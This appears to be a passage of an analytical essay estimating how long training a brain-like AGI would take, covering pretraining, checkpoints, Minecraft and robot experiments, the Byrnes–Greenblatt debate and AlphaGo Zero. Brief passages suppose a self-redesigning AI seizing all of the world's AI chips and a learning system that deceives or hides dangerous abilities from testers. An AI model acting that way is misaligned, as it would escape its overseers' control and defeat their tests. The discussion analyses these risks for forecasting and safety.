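Unfreezing the encoder would let the learner correct it, but could also make it less accurate on unfamiliar inputs. Ananya Kumar and colleagues compared retraining whole image networks with training only a new final layer. Retraining the whole network gave about 2% higher accuracy than training only the final layer on familiar kinds of images, but about 7% lower accuracy on unfamiliar kinds.

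Even a perfect vision encoder might save little time. People born blind never learn to see, yet they don't grow up any faster than sighted people. Children learn to see while they are also learning to move and talk, so not having to learn one of these skills would shorten childhood only if the others couldn't be learned until after it.

### Moving knowledge into a new design

Distillation means training one network to reproduce the outputs of another. In 2024, Aviv Bick and colleagues used it to move the language model Phi-1.5 into a different architecture, Mamba. Phi-1.5 processes each word using the earlier words directly, while Mamba uses a running summary of them. The researchers copied the parts the two designs shared, then trained the rest to match the original, first piece by piece and then as a whole. The new model kept most of the original's accuracy after training on 3 billion tokens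 of text, whereas Microsoft had used 150 billion to train Phi-1.5.

Both designs learn by backpropagation and predict the next token, but a brain-like learner might have much less in common with an LLM. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, places AI designs on a family tree and considers how recent an ancestor AGI will share with today's LLMs. It argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning too.

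A brain-like program might branch off earlier than that, since nobody knows whether brains calculate anything like a gradient. Developers might then be unable to match the two designs piece by piece. If so, the new program could only train on the old model's outputs, as it would on any other text, and distillation would save little more time than a tutor would.

Transferred knowledge also would not enable a system to keep learning. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes argues that this ability has to come from the program that updates the connections. A brain-like learner would already have such a program, so it would need only the old model's knowledge. But that program might overwrite the knowledge before the learner could use it.

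### A childhood that developers can reuse

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network partway through its training. Once a team had raised a brain-like agent to the level of a five-year-old, every later run of the same program could start from a checkpoint saved at that point. A child's first five years contain about 21,000 waking hours, so at k = 100 each later run would be about nine days shorter. Starting from an adult checkpoint would skip childhood and leave only the training for particular jobs.

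When developers change the program, components trained for the old version may not be compatible with the new one. OpenAI made more than 20 substantial changes to OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 system, in ten months, and each time it adapted the existing network instead of starting again. It estimated that restarting after every change would have taken 40 months. It later trained a new network from scratch on the final design, and after two months that network beat the old one in over 98% of games. This result fits Ash and Adams's finding that warm starts can produce worse networks.

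At k = 100, restarting a brain-like learner 20 times, at 49 days each, would take its developers about 2.7 years. They would probably reuse checkpoints while experimenting, then raise a new learner from birth once the design had settled. The first team would still have to run one full childhood, but others could skip it by obtaining that team's checkpoint and program.

### Learning Minecraft from video first

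OpenAI has tested how much a pretrained start helps an agent that then learns by trial and error. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) set an agent the task of making a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft with an ordinary mouse and keyboard. It had to collect wood, make tools, smelt iron and dig for diamonds. Collecting even one log takes 60 attack actions in a row. An agent that acted at random, with a 50% chance of attacking at each step, would succeed once in 2⁶⁰ (about a billion billion) attempts.

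Online videos show how people play, but not which keys they press. OpenAI therefore recorded the key presses and mouse movements of paid players over almost 2,000 hours of play, and used these recordings to train a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of recordings would have been enough. The network labeled the actions in 70,000 hours of online video, and the researchers used the labeled video to train the agent to predict what a player would do next.

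Seventy thousand hours of Minecraft video is about as long as a person's waking childhood. The agent went through it 30 times in nine days on 720 graphics chips, a rate of almost 10,000 hours of video per hour. The chips reached this speed by processing many clips at once. Pretraining on recordings can therefore replace some serial experience with data that developers can process in parallel.

After training only to copy players, the agent made just 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Baker and colleagues then rewarded it for each item it obtained on the way to a diamond pickaxe, over about 1.3 million ten-minute games, which add up to more than 20 years of play.

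| Starting point for trial and error | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| Random connections | Almost nothing; it never collected logs reliably |
| Pretraining on all the video | Every step up to mining iron ore and making furnaces |
| The same, plus extra training on videos of the early game | Iron pickaxes in over 80% of games, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxes in 2.5% |
| The same, but without a penalty for drifting from the pretrained agent | Only early items, such as logs, planks and crafting tables |

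Human players with the same goal made iron pickaxes in 57% of games, found diamonds in 15% and made diamond pickaxes in 12%.

The last row of the table shows how new learning can destroy inherited skills. The pretrained agent had seen players smelt iron, but it could not benefit from this until it learned the earlier steps. Without the penalty, it apparently lost the later skills while practicing the earlier ones. A brain-like learner that started with someone else's knowledge might need similar protection.

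Trial and error can succeed without pretraining. The 2023 version of Dreamer found diamonds after starting from scratch, although it had a better learning algorithm and simpler controls than the agent in the experiment.

### Robots built on vision-language models

Robotics researchers often start with a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text, and train it further to produce movements. *VLM4VLA* (2026) compares three such models with the same networks started from random connections. On a test that gives the robot five tasks in a row, the pretrained networks completed an average of 3.5 to 4.1 tasks, and the others 1.1 to 1.8. On another test, the pretrained networks succeeded 47% to 55% of the time, and the others 15% to 18%.

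*StarVLA-α* (2026) also reports that models started from random weights did much worse than pretrained ones on every benchmark, even with the same robot training. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026) found that random starts caused a drop of more than 20% on every benchmark, though it cites evidence that a better vision-language model doesn't necessarily make a better robot controller. In its tests of adapting the model before robot training, training a small set of added weights and freezing the original ones worked better than retraining everything, so preserving the original knowledge mattered here too.

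The connection between the two parts can be very simple. *VLA-0* (2025) describes a robot controller that uses an unmodified vision-language model and writes each movement as a string of whole numbers. It outperformed specialized controllers on benchmark tasks after training only on examples of those tasks.

These robots still need a lot of practice data. The company Physical Intelligence trained its first general controller, π0, on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, roughly as many hours as a child is awake in its first three years. In 2025 its successor, π0.5, learned to tidy unfamiliar homes with about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing household tasks, but that data supplied less than 3% of the examples in the main phase of training. The rest included data from other robots and from the web.

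Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to need much less experience than today's robots, because a person who takes the controls of an unfamiliar robot improves rapidly within a few hours. If he is right, pretraining would matter less to a brain-like AGI than to those robots. The robot results are only indirect evidence about whether pretrained components would be compatible with a brain-like AGI, because the pretrained models and the robot controllers built from them are the same kind of network and learn in the same way.

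### Whether imitation would help

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt argued that developers can combine almost any kind of AI with imitation of human data. Even if brains imitate less than LLMs do, he thinks developers could modify a brain-like algorithm and use 10²⁶ FLOP to train it to imitate the best data available. An early, inefficient version would then be useful sooner, and progress would look smoother. At the price he gives for a human lifetime of computing, the imitation training would cost about $67 million.

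Byrnes thinks this misunderstands how people learn from one another. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) explains that when an LLM trains on text in which the next letter is "a", it becomes more likely to write "a". A person who hears a sound learns to expect it, but saying it requires commands to the mouth, and there is no simple way to translate the expectation into those commands. He says people imitate others only when something motivates them. A teenager may take up skateboarding if she admires someone who does it, and avoid it if she despises them.

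Byrnes asked Greenblatt to imagine a module in Alice's brain that made her repeat whatever she had heard Bob say in the same situation. Normally, if Bob said something she didn't understand, she would say "huh?" and perhaps find out what he meant. Byrnes expects the module to hinder her understanding. Being able to predict Bob's words would help her, because she would not have to repeat them.

Greenblatt replied that LLMs do more than repeat, since training on random computer code makes them better at many other things. He thinks people learn in a similar way without noticing. He didn't mind if Byrnes called this prediction, as long as human data made progress through the human range more gradual. He cares about whether developers can find some way to use the data, even if the brain's algorithm couldn't use it unaided.

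The Minecraft results favor Greenblatt. The agent had no motive to copy players, but it copied them anyway, and this made its later learning possible. OpenAI also found a way to use a small number of labeled recordings to translate what the agent saw into what it should do. Inferring a person's muscle commands from video would be much harder than inferring which keys a player pressed, but this doesn't refute Greenblatt's argument.

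Studies of children give him some support too. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward from a box, and included some useless steps. When the box was transparent, making it clear which steps were useless, the chimpanzees mostly skipped them, while the children mostly copied them. The children may have wanted to copy, as Byrnes would say. But copying useless actions evidently doesn't stop children from later learning to understand things.

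Good evidence also supports Byrnes's view of prediction. V-JEPA 2 learned to control robot arms after training mostly on predicting video. Vision-language models help robots even though the captions they learn to produce don't control a robot's movements, so the benefit must come largely from what the models have learned about objects and words.

Developers might be able to use human data, as Greenblatt proposes, and still avoid the problem that worries Byrnes. They could connect a learner to a network that predicts human text. Such a network can also imitate the text, but the learner wouldn't have to repeat its predictions, just as Alice could predict very well what Bob would say and still decide for herself what to say. This depends on the learner being able to read the network's predictions.

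Byrnes also makes a narrower claim, that once brain-like AI does something impressive that LLMs can't, little more work is needed to reach superintelligence. He expects a system that relies on imitation to be no better than an LLM, and probably worse, so a hybrid at the level of an LLM wouldn't prove him wrong. He compares LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Greenblatt answered that this comparison implies LLMs will do a large share of human work before the new kind of AI overtakes them, which is very different from a small group surprising the world.

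In a later essay, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, Byrnes gives an invented example in which imitation doubles a model's chance of completing a task 322 times, and trial and error then doubles it only ten more times. He uses the example to show how much of LLMs' ability comes from imitation, but those last ten doublings raise the success rate from 0.1% to 90%. If a half-finished brain-like algorithm could add even a few doublings to what an LLM can do, companies would want it long before it could become capable by learning on its own.

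Byrnes doubts that anyone could add parts of the brain's algorithm to an LLM in this way. He thinks that the cortex is what matters, and that LLM researchers already know the brain's other useful tricks. To show otherwise, Greenblatt would need something nobody has, an incomplete version of the cortex's algorithm that improves an LLM.

### Shorter training and earlier products

A five-year-old checkpoint and a tutor that halved school hours would together save about 12 days at k = 100, reducing the 15 to 49 days for a human amount of experience to between 3 and 37. Neither would remove the need for practice with a real body or real people, so W could still make the run take longer.

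Greenblatt's hybrid could save more, but someone would have to build it first. A two-week run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 207,000 H100s. A company that spent that much would probably want to sell the result, so customers and governments could see what the new algorithm can do before it is finished. Byrnes concedes that an early version might make money in robotics.

He expects developers to feel little pressure to release anything if training is cheap, because they won't need revenue to buy more chips and their engineers could be improving the system instead. A small team could use an existing LLM as a tutor and reuse its own checkpoints without releasing a product. Outsiders are therefore likely to get more warning from pretraining if developers have to build an expensive hybrid than if they can privately reuse what they already have.

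## From training time to abrupt arrival

In 2021, Byrnes used a 30-year childhood, following Cotra, and a speed-up of about 80. The first two rows below put those figures into T = W + S/k. The other rows add two hypothetical figures, a shorter childhood and a year of practice with real people and robots.

| Serial experience (S) | Speed-up (k) | World-paced experience (W) | Length of the run (T) |
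|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1 | none | 30 years |
| 30 years | 80 | none | 137 days |
| 5 years | 80 | none | 23 days |
| 5 years | 80 | 1 year | about 13 months |
| 5 years | 1,000 | 1 year | about 12 months |

A fast computer and a short childhood reduce the run from 30 years to about three weeks. One year of real-world practice (W) then raises it to 13 months, 94% of which is W. A computer more than ten times faster would save only three more weeks. Once W reaches a few months, developers would gain more from a good substitute for real-world practice than from better chips.

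### From five years to two weeks

In 2021 Byrnes thought it plausible, meaning a probability above roughly 25%, that waiting for training runs would add less than five years to the development of a brain-like AGI. The five-year figure covered all the full runs in a project, whereas the two-week estimate in *Foom & Doom 1* covers one. But a single run on his 2021 figures takes almost ten times as long as two weeks, so he had still come to expect much faster training.

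The newer estimate assumes a combined speed-up of 100 or more. A speed-up of exactly 100 would turn 20 years into 10 weeks and 30 years into 16 weeks. Byrnes's two-week figure is consistent with the "100+" he wrote, but it requires a combined speed-up of about 520 for a 20-year childhood, or 780 for a 30-year one.

A shorter childhood could make up the difference, because 36,000 hours of experience would take 15 days at k = 100. But Byrnes's factor of 100 already includes savings from removing human inefficiencies, so applying all of it to a childhood without sleep or wasted time would count those savings twice. The table below keeps the factors separate, using the earlier estimate of the longest chain of lessons.

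| Change | Reduction | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 20 years |
| The learner never sleeps | 1.5 times | 13.3 years |
| Ten copies share everything outside the longest chain of lessons | 3.6 times | 3.7 years |
| Each copy runs at k = 100 | 100 times | 13.5 days |

The combined speed-up is about 540, so two weeks is possible in theory. That would require copies that merge without losing anything, chips that can run each copy at k = 100, and no real-world practice. At k = 20, the record for simulating a square millimeter of cortex, the same run would take 68 days. A month of real-world practice would add a month to either figure.

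### One run and a whole project

A project may need several full runs, one after another, with engineering work between them:

**length of project = engineering time + (full runs in sequence × T)**

Runs that take place side by side count only once. Leaving out the engineering, the totals are:

| Length of one run | 1 run | 5 runs in sequence | 20 runs in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 10 weeks | 9 months |
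| 137 days | 4.5 months | 1.9 years | 7.5 years |
| 13 months | 13 months | 5.3 years | 21 years |

Byrnes guessed in 2021 that one or two full runs, along with many smaller studies, might be enough. He gave the example of GPT-3, a 2020 language model that he believed OpenAI had trained at full size only once, after using smaller models to choose its settings. He also expected developers to salvage many flawed runs and to try several ideas at once.

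Small trials worked for GPT-3 because language models improve fairly predictably as they get larger. A lifelong learner could have faults that depend on its age instead of its size. The simulated ant that Dohare and colleagues trained walked better and better for 3 million steps before it began to fail, so a shorter trial would have missed the problem.

Saved copies help only if developers have one from before the fault began. If a learner starts to reason badly at age 15 because of something it learned in infancy, the developers have to start over, and at k = 80 they will wait 68 days to find out whether a repair worked. They could test ten repairs at once, but they couldn't use the results to design the next round until the learners reached that age.

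Tests on simpler minds may be faster. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that rat brains might already contain all the fundamental insights, in which case a researcher could reach a human-level mind largely by making the network bigger. A rat is fully grown at about three months, so at k = 100 its upbringing would take less than a day. Developers could find many faults this way, though not those that arise only in a learner that talks, studies and has friends.

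Engineering could take longer than training. In 2021, Byrnes estimated that it would take three to six years, based on the history of deep learning. Seven years passed between AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and GPT-2, a language model with over a billion connection strengths. In those years, companies released the main programming tools for neural networks, and Google built its first chips for running them. Byrnes thought a new algorithm would need less time because it could use the existing data centers and many of the same engineers. He thought engineering and training together could plausibly take under ten years.

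His 2025 forecast starts counting at a point when much of this engineering is already complete, which is one reason it is so short.

### From unimpressive to superintelligent

Byrnes defines superintelligence as the ability to figure things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Once a brain-like system does anything impressive, he expects its developers to need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, in which the same step takes millions of person-years. In calendar time, he expects the change from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligent to take between zero and two years. At the low end, a single training run would make the system first impressive and then superintelligent, perhaps within a week.

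Two years is enough time for 52 consecutive two-week runs or five 137-day runs, but only one complete 13-month run. If the learner needs a year of real-world practice, Byrnes's upper figure holds only if the developers get nearly everything right the first time.

His main argument is that a system that reaches human understanding on its own, without copying it from people, should be able to go further. Developers could give it more neurons, speed and curiosity, and run more copies. He asks people who expect slow progress what obstacle could keep a system that already does impressive work from reaching superintelligence despite hundreds of person-years of experiments. He thinks that if developers did get stuck, roughly 100,000 existing neuroscience papers would help them find the missing details.

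The resulting system would still have things to learn. Byrnes says that if its training had included nothing about cryptocurrency, it might spend a day learning the subject, which he equates to months or years of subjective time. At k = 100, a day is a little over three months of subjective time. Fitting two years of study into a day would require k ≈ 730.

Byrnes doesn't think an abrupt arrival requires a system that redesigns itself, though he expects self-redesign could speed things up further. Training time would also limit self-redesign, as Cannell explains in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. If each redesign needs a new training run with ten times as much computing, even a system that seized all of the roughly one million high-end AI chips that existed in 2023 would soon slow down. Cannell thinks it might manage three steps in a week, starting from a human-level run of 10²⁴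 FLOP, but by his own figures the third step alone would take almost 12 days. His calculation also leaves out serial experience. A redesigned learner that started from birth would have to live through another childhood, which at k = 100 could take up to 49 days.

### Why Greenblatt expects a slower arrival

Greenblatt puts the probability at about 3% that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s will build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. He adds that the team must do it before any larger, better-funded group creates powerful AI, and that other groups must not be deliberately holding back for a long period, for example because of regulation. He says he would forecast slightly more than 3% out of respect for people who disagree with him.

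This isn't an estimate of training time, because a learner could train for a year and go from unimpressive to superintelligent only in the last two weeks, or finish training in two weeks after its developers had spent years selling weaker versions. The 3% also doesn't cover most of what Byrnes predicts, since a leap that took 18 months, or that happened at a large company, would fit his forecast but not meet Greenblatt's conditions.

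Greenblatt puts the chance of a jump worth at least two years of normal AI progress at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% at any point before extreme superintelligence. He thinks the whole transition will more likely take between six months and a few years.

His main reason is that weak and expensive versions of a technology usually come first. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, somebody with a much bigger cluster will train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Improving an algorithm from 1,000 times less efficient than the brain to equally efficient would take time, and people would see the early versions at work. He doesn't think a simple core idea would make this quick. He says an engineer could explain the core of a modern LLM in about 30 pages, but developing it still took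 many years of research.

Byrnes replies that the LLM comparison is misleading. He studied the sources of LLMs' efficiency gains and concluded that much of the long series of improvements depended on LLMs' need for huge amounts of data and computing, which a brain-like program wouldn't share. His reply is reasonable for problems specific to LLMs but less convincing about speed, because teams simulating a small patch of cortex took years to make an already published model run faster.

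By late 2026, the largest AI data centers can supply all or nearly all of the computing for a two-week run, even if the first version is 1,000 times less efficient than the brain. A chip shortage would therefore delay a new algorithm less than it once would have. AI systems also write much of the code at leading AI companies, which could shorten the engineering between runs. But faster engineering wouldn't make real people answer faster or reveal a fault before the learner is old enough to show it.

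Greenblatt also points out that people who expected a small group to make a sudden leap generally didn't predict the enormous investment in AI. He treats this as evidence of about 2 to 1 for a slower arrival. Someone who had given a sudden leap a 50% chance would lower that to 33%, and someone at 90% would lower it to 82%. This evidence is weaker for anyone who agrees with Byrnes that LLMs, where most of the money has gone, are a different technology.

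### Whether half a brain is useful

Another reader of *Foom & Doom 1* argued that evolution must have built the brain from many innovations that were each useful separately, because natural selection keeps a change only if it helps the animal that has it. If there were, say, 20 innovations, developers who had found half might have a system that was very expensive to run, or about as capable as an unskilled person. They would still have to discover the rest, which could take years. The reader acknowledged that one innovation might provide most of the value.

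A third reader answered with an analogy to the steam engine. Inventors developed it gradually from cruder machines, each of which worked. But someone who copies a modern steam engine one piece at a time may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Neuroscientists study the brain in whatever order their instruments allow, which may not be the order in which it evolved.

Byrnes accepted that early versions would work badly. He claims that nobody will find them impressive until they are nearly complete, because LLMs can already do so much. This is a good answer to the evolutionary argument. An innovation that helps a lizard find food is useful to the lizard, but a company can't sell it to a customer who already has a chatbot. As LLMs improve, a new kind of AI has to get further before outsiders notice it.

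How much work would remain after the first impressive version is still an open question, as the second reader pointed out. Building that version could be hard, and getting from it to superintelligence could be hard too. Byrnes's case that the second step is easy depends largely on there being a simple core to discover, which nobody can check yet.

### AlphaGo Zero and the human range

People on both sides cite AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), after 36 hours of training it overtook the earlier version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Greenblatt estimates from DeepMind's published training curve that between hours 15 and 40 it went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to slightly better than the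 best.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took this as evidence that AI can advance very fast without redesigning itself. Players had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries, and the program surpassed them without using any of it. He was continuing an old argument with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected progress to come from many specialized parts developed across the economy. Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was one more good general tool, like the methods computers use to sort lists. He thought a system able to do most jobs in the economy would need a complicated combination of many tools, so finding one more was little evidence that a single team could overtake everybody else.

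The history of computer Go looks much slower. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) finds that programs took more than 30 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman play. For chess, AI Impacts puts the time at around 50 years. Greenblatt makes the same point, and adds that programs using human examples and rules of thumb played Go quite well before AlphaGo Zero.

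The 30 years include the search for a good algorithm and the wait for fast enough computers, whereas AlphaGo Zero's 25 hours came after DeepMind had both. Byrnes's forecast covers an intermediate period, which starts when a new method first does something impressive. For Go, that was arguably October 2015, when an earlier AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui. AlphaGo Zero appeared two years later, at the upper end of Byrnes's range. But DeepMind had played public matches in the meantime, so people had plenty of notice.

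Greenblatt also warns against reading too much into a single training curve. Engineers usually make smaller updates to a network as training goes on, which can make its late progress look unusually fast. The Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* gives Elo ratings, which measure players' relative strength. Ke Jie, the top human, was rated about 3,700, so a player rated 4,000 would beat him in roughly 85% of games. AlphaGo Zero passed 4,000 in three days, and its final version, which used a larger network, reached almost 5,200 in 40 days.

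Allowing for these complications, Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled human player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing. If that carried over to general intelligence, the 620 H100s he implies would fit a human lifetime into two weeks would become 18,600 to 186,000. A large company could get that many without waiting years for new chips, but a small team could not. However, he expects extra computing to bring smaller gains for AI near the level of top humans. If those smaller gains applied all the way from skilled to strongly superhuman, it would take about 40,000 times as much computing.

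For training time, the most important fact about AlphaGo Zero is that it played many games at once. Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* reports that it played 4.9 million games in three days of training. DeepMind allowed about 0.4 seconds per move, so if a typical game lasted 200 moves, playing them one after another would have taken over 12 years, and about 1,500 must have been running at once. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that its successor, AlphaZero, became superhuman within 24 hours. Cannell notes that this took about 5,000 of Google's AI chips. He adds that a small, fast network can predict everything that happens on a Go board, but a network that models the real world has to be huge.

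In the formula, W is zero for Go, and copies can share nearly all of S. A brain-like learner might have neither advantage. If it had to live through the years from 15 to 30 in sequence to become an expert, that would take 55 days at k = 100, even without real-world practice. AlphaGo Zero therefore shows that a system can cross the human range in about a day when its experience is easy to simulate and divide among copies, but it gives much less reason to expect the same from a system that has to learn about people.

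### What developers would see, and what outsiders would miss

If 20 years of childhood pass in two weeks, each subjective year lasts about 17 hours. A learner that was ten years old when staff left on Friday evening would be a teenager when they returned on Monday morning. In a 13-month run, each year would last almost three weeks, which would give staff enough time for careful tests at every age. They could check whether the learner understands other people's mistaken beliefs, whether it lies when lying would benefit it, and how it treats weaker agents that can't report it.

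Developers could also lengthen a short childhood by pausing it after every subjective year, but a rival might then finish first. Byrnes thinks only a group that is far ahead and very good at keeping secrets could deliberately slow down without being overtaken, and that this would spread out the arrival by months at most.

Testing a system at one age gives limited reassurance about how it will behave at the next. A system that learns throughout its life might fail a hacking test on Monday and work out how to hack on Tuesday. Some dangerous behavior also requires adult abilities, so a young system that has never deceived anyone successfully may just be bad at deception. One commenter, who had spent years in a laboratory that modeled the cortex, hoped that brain-like systems would learn badly before they learned well, because watching a machine teach itself might make people take the danger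 seriously while they still had time to act. Byrnes expects the bad learners to look like toy research projects, which seem unlikely to alarm anyone.

Outsiders might notice nothing even if the childhood lasted a year. Byrnes thinks that brain-like AI, just before it succeeds, will probably have a reputation like that of probabilistic programming, a research field that most people ignore although it has some enthusiasts and a few commercial uses. A machine with the abilities of an eight-year-old would look poor beside an LLM, so its makers would have little reason to release it. They might also hold it back because they worried about safety or the machine's welfare.

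World-paced experience would be harder to hide. A learner that needs a year with real people needs teachers, playmates and robot technicians, any of whom could talk to a journalist or a regulator. By contrast, a handful of people in a rented server room could train a learner entirely on simulators and recordings.

A long training period would also do little to slow events after it ended, because the developers could copy the trained AI straight away. Hundreds of copies could be at work the next day, whether training had taken two weeks or 13 months.
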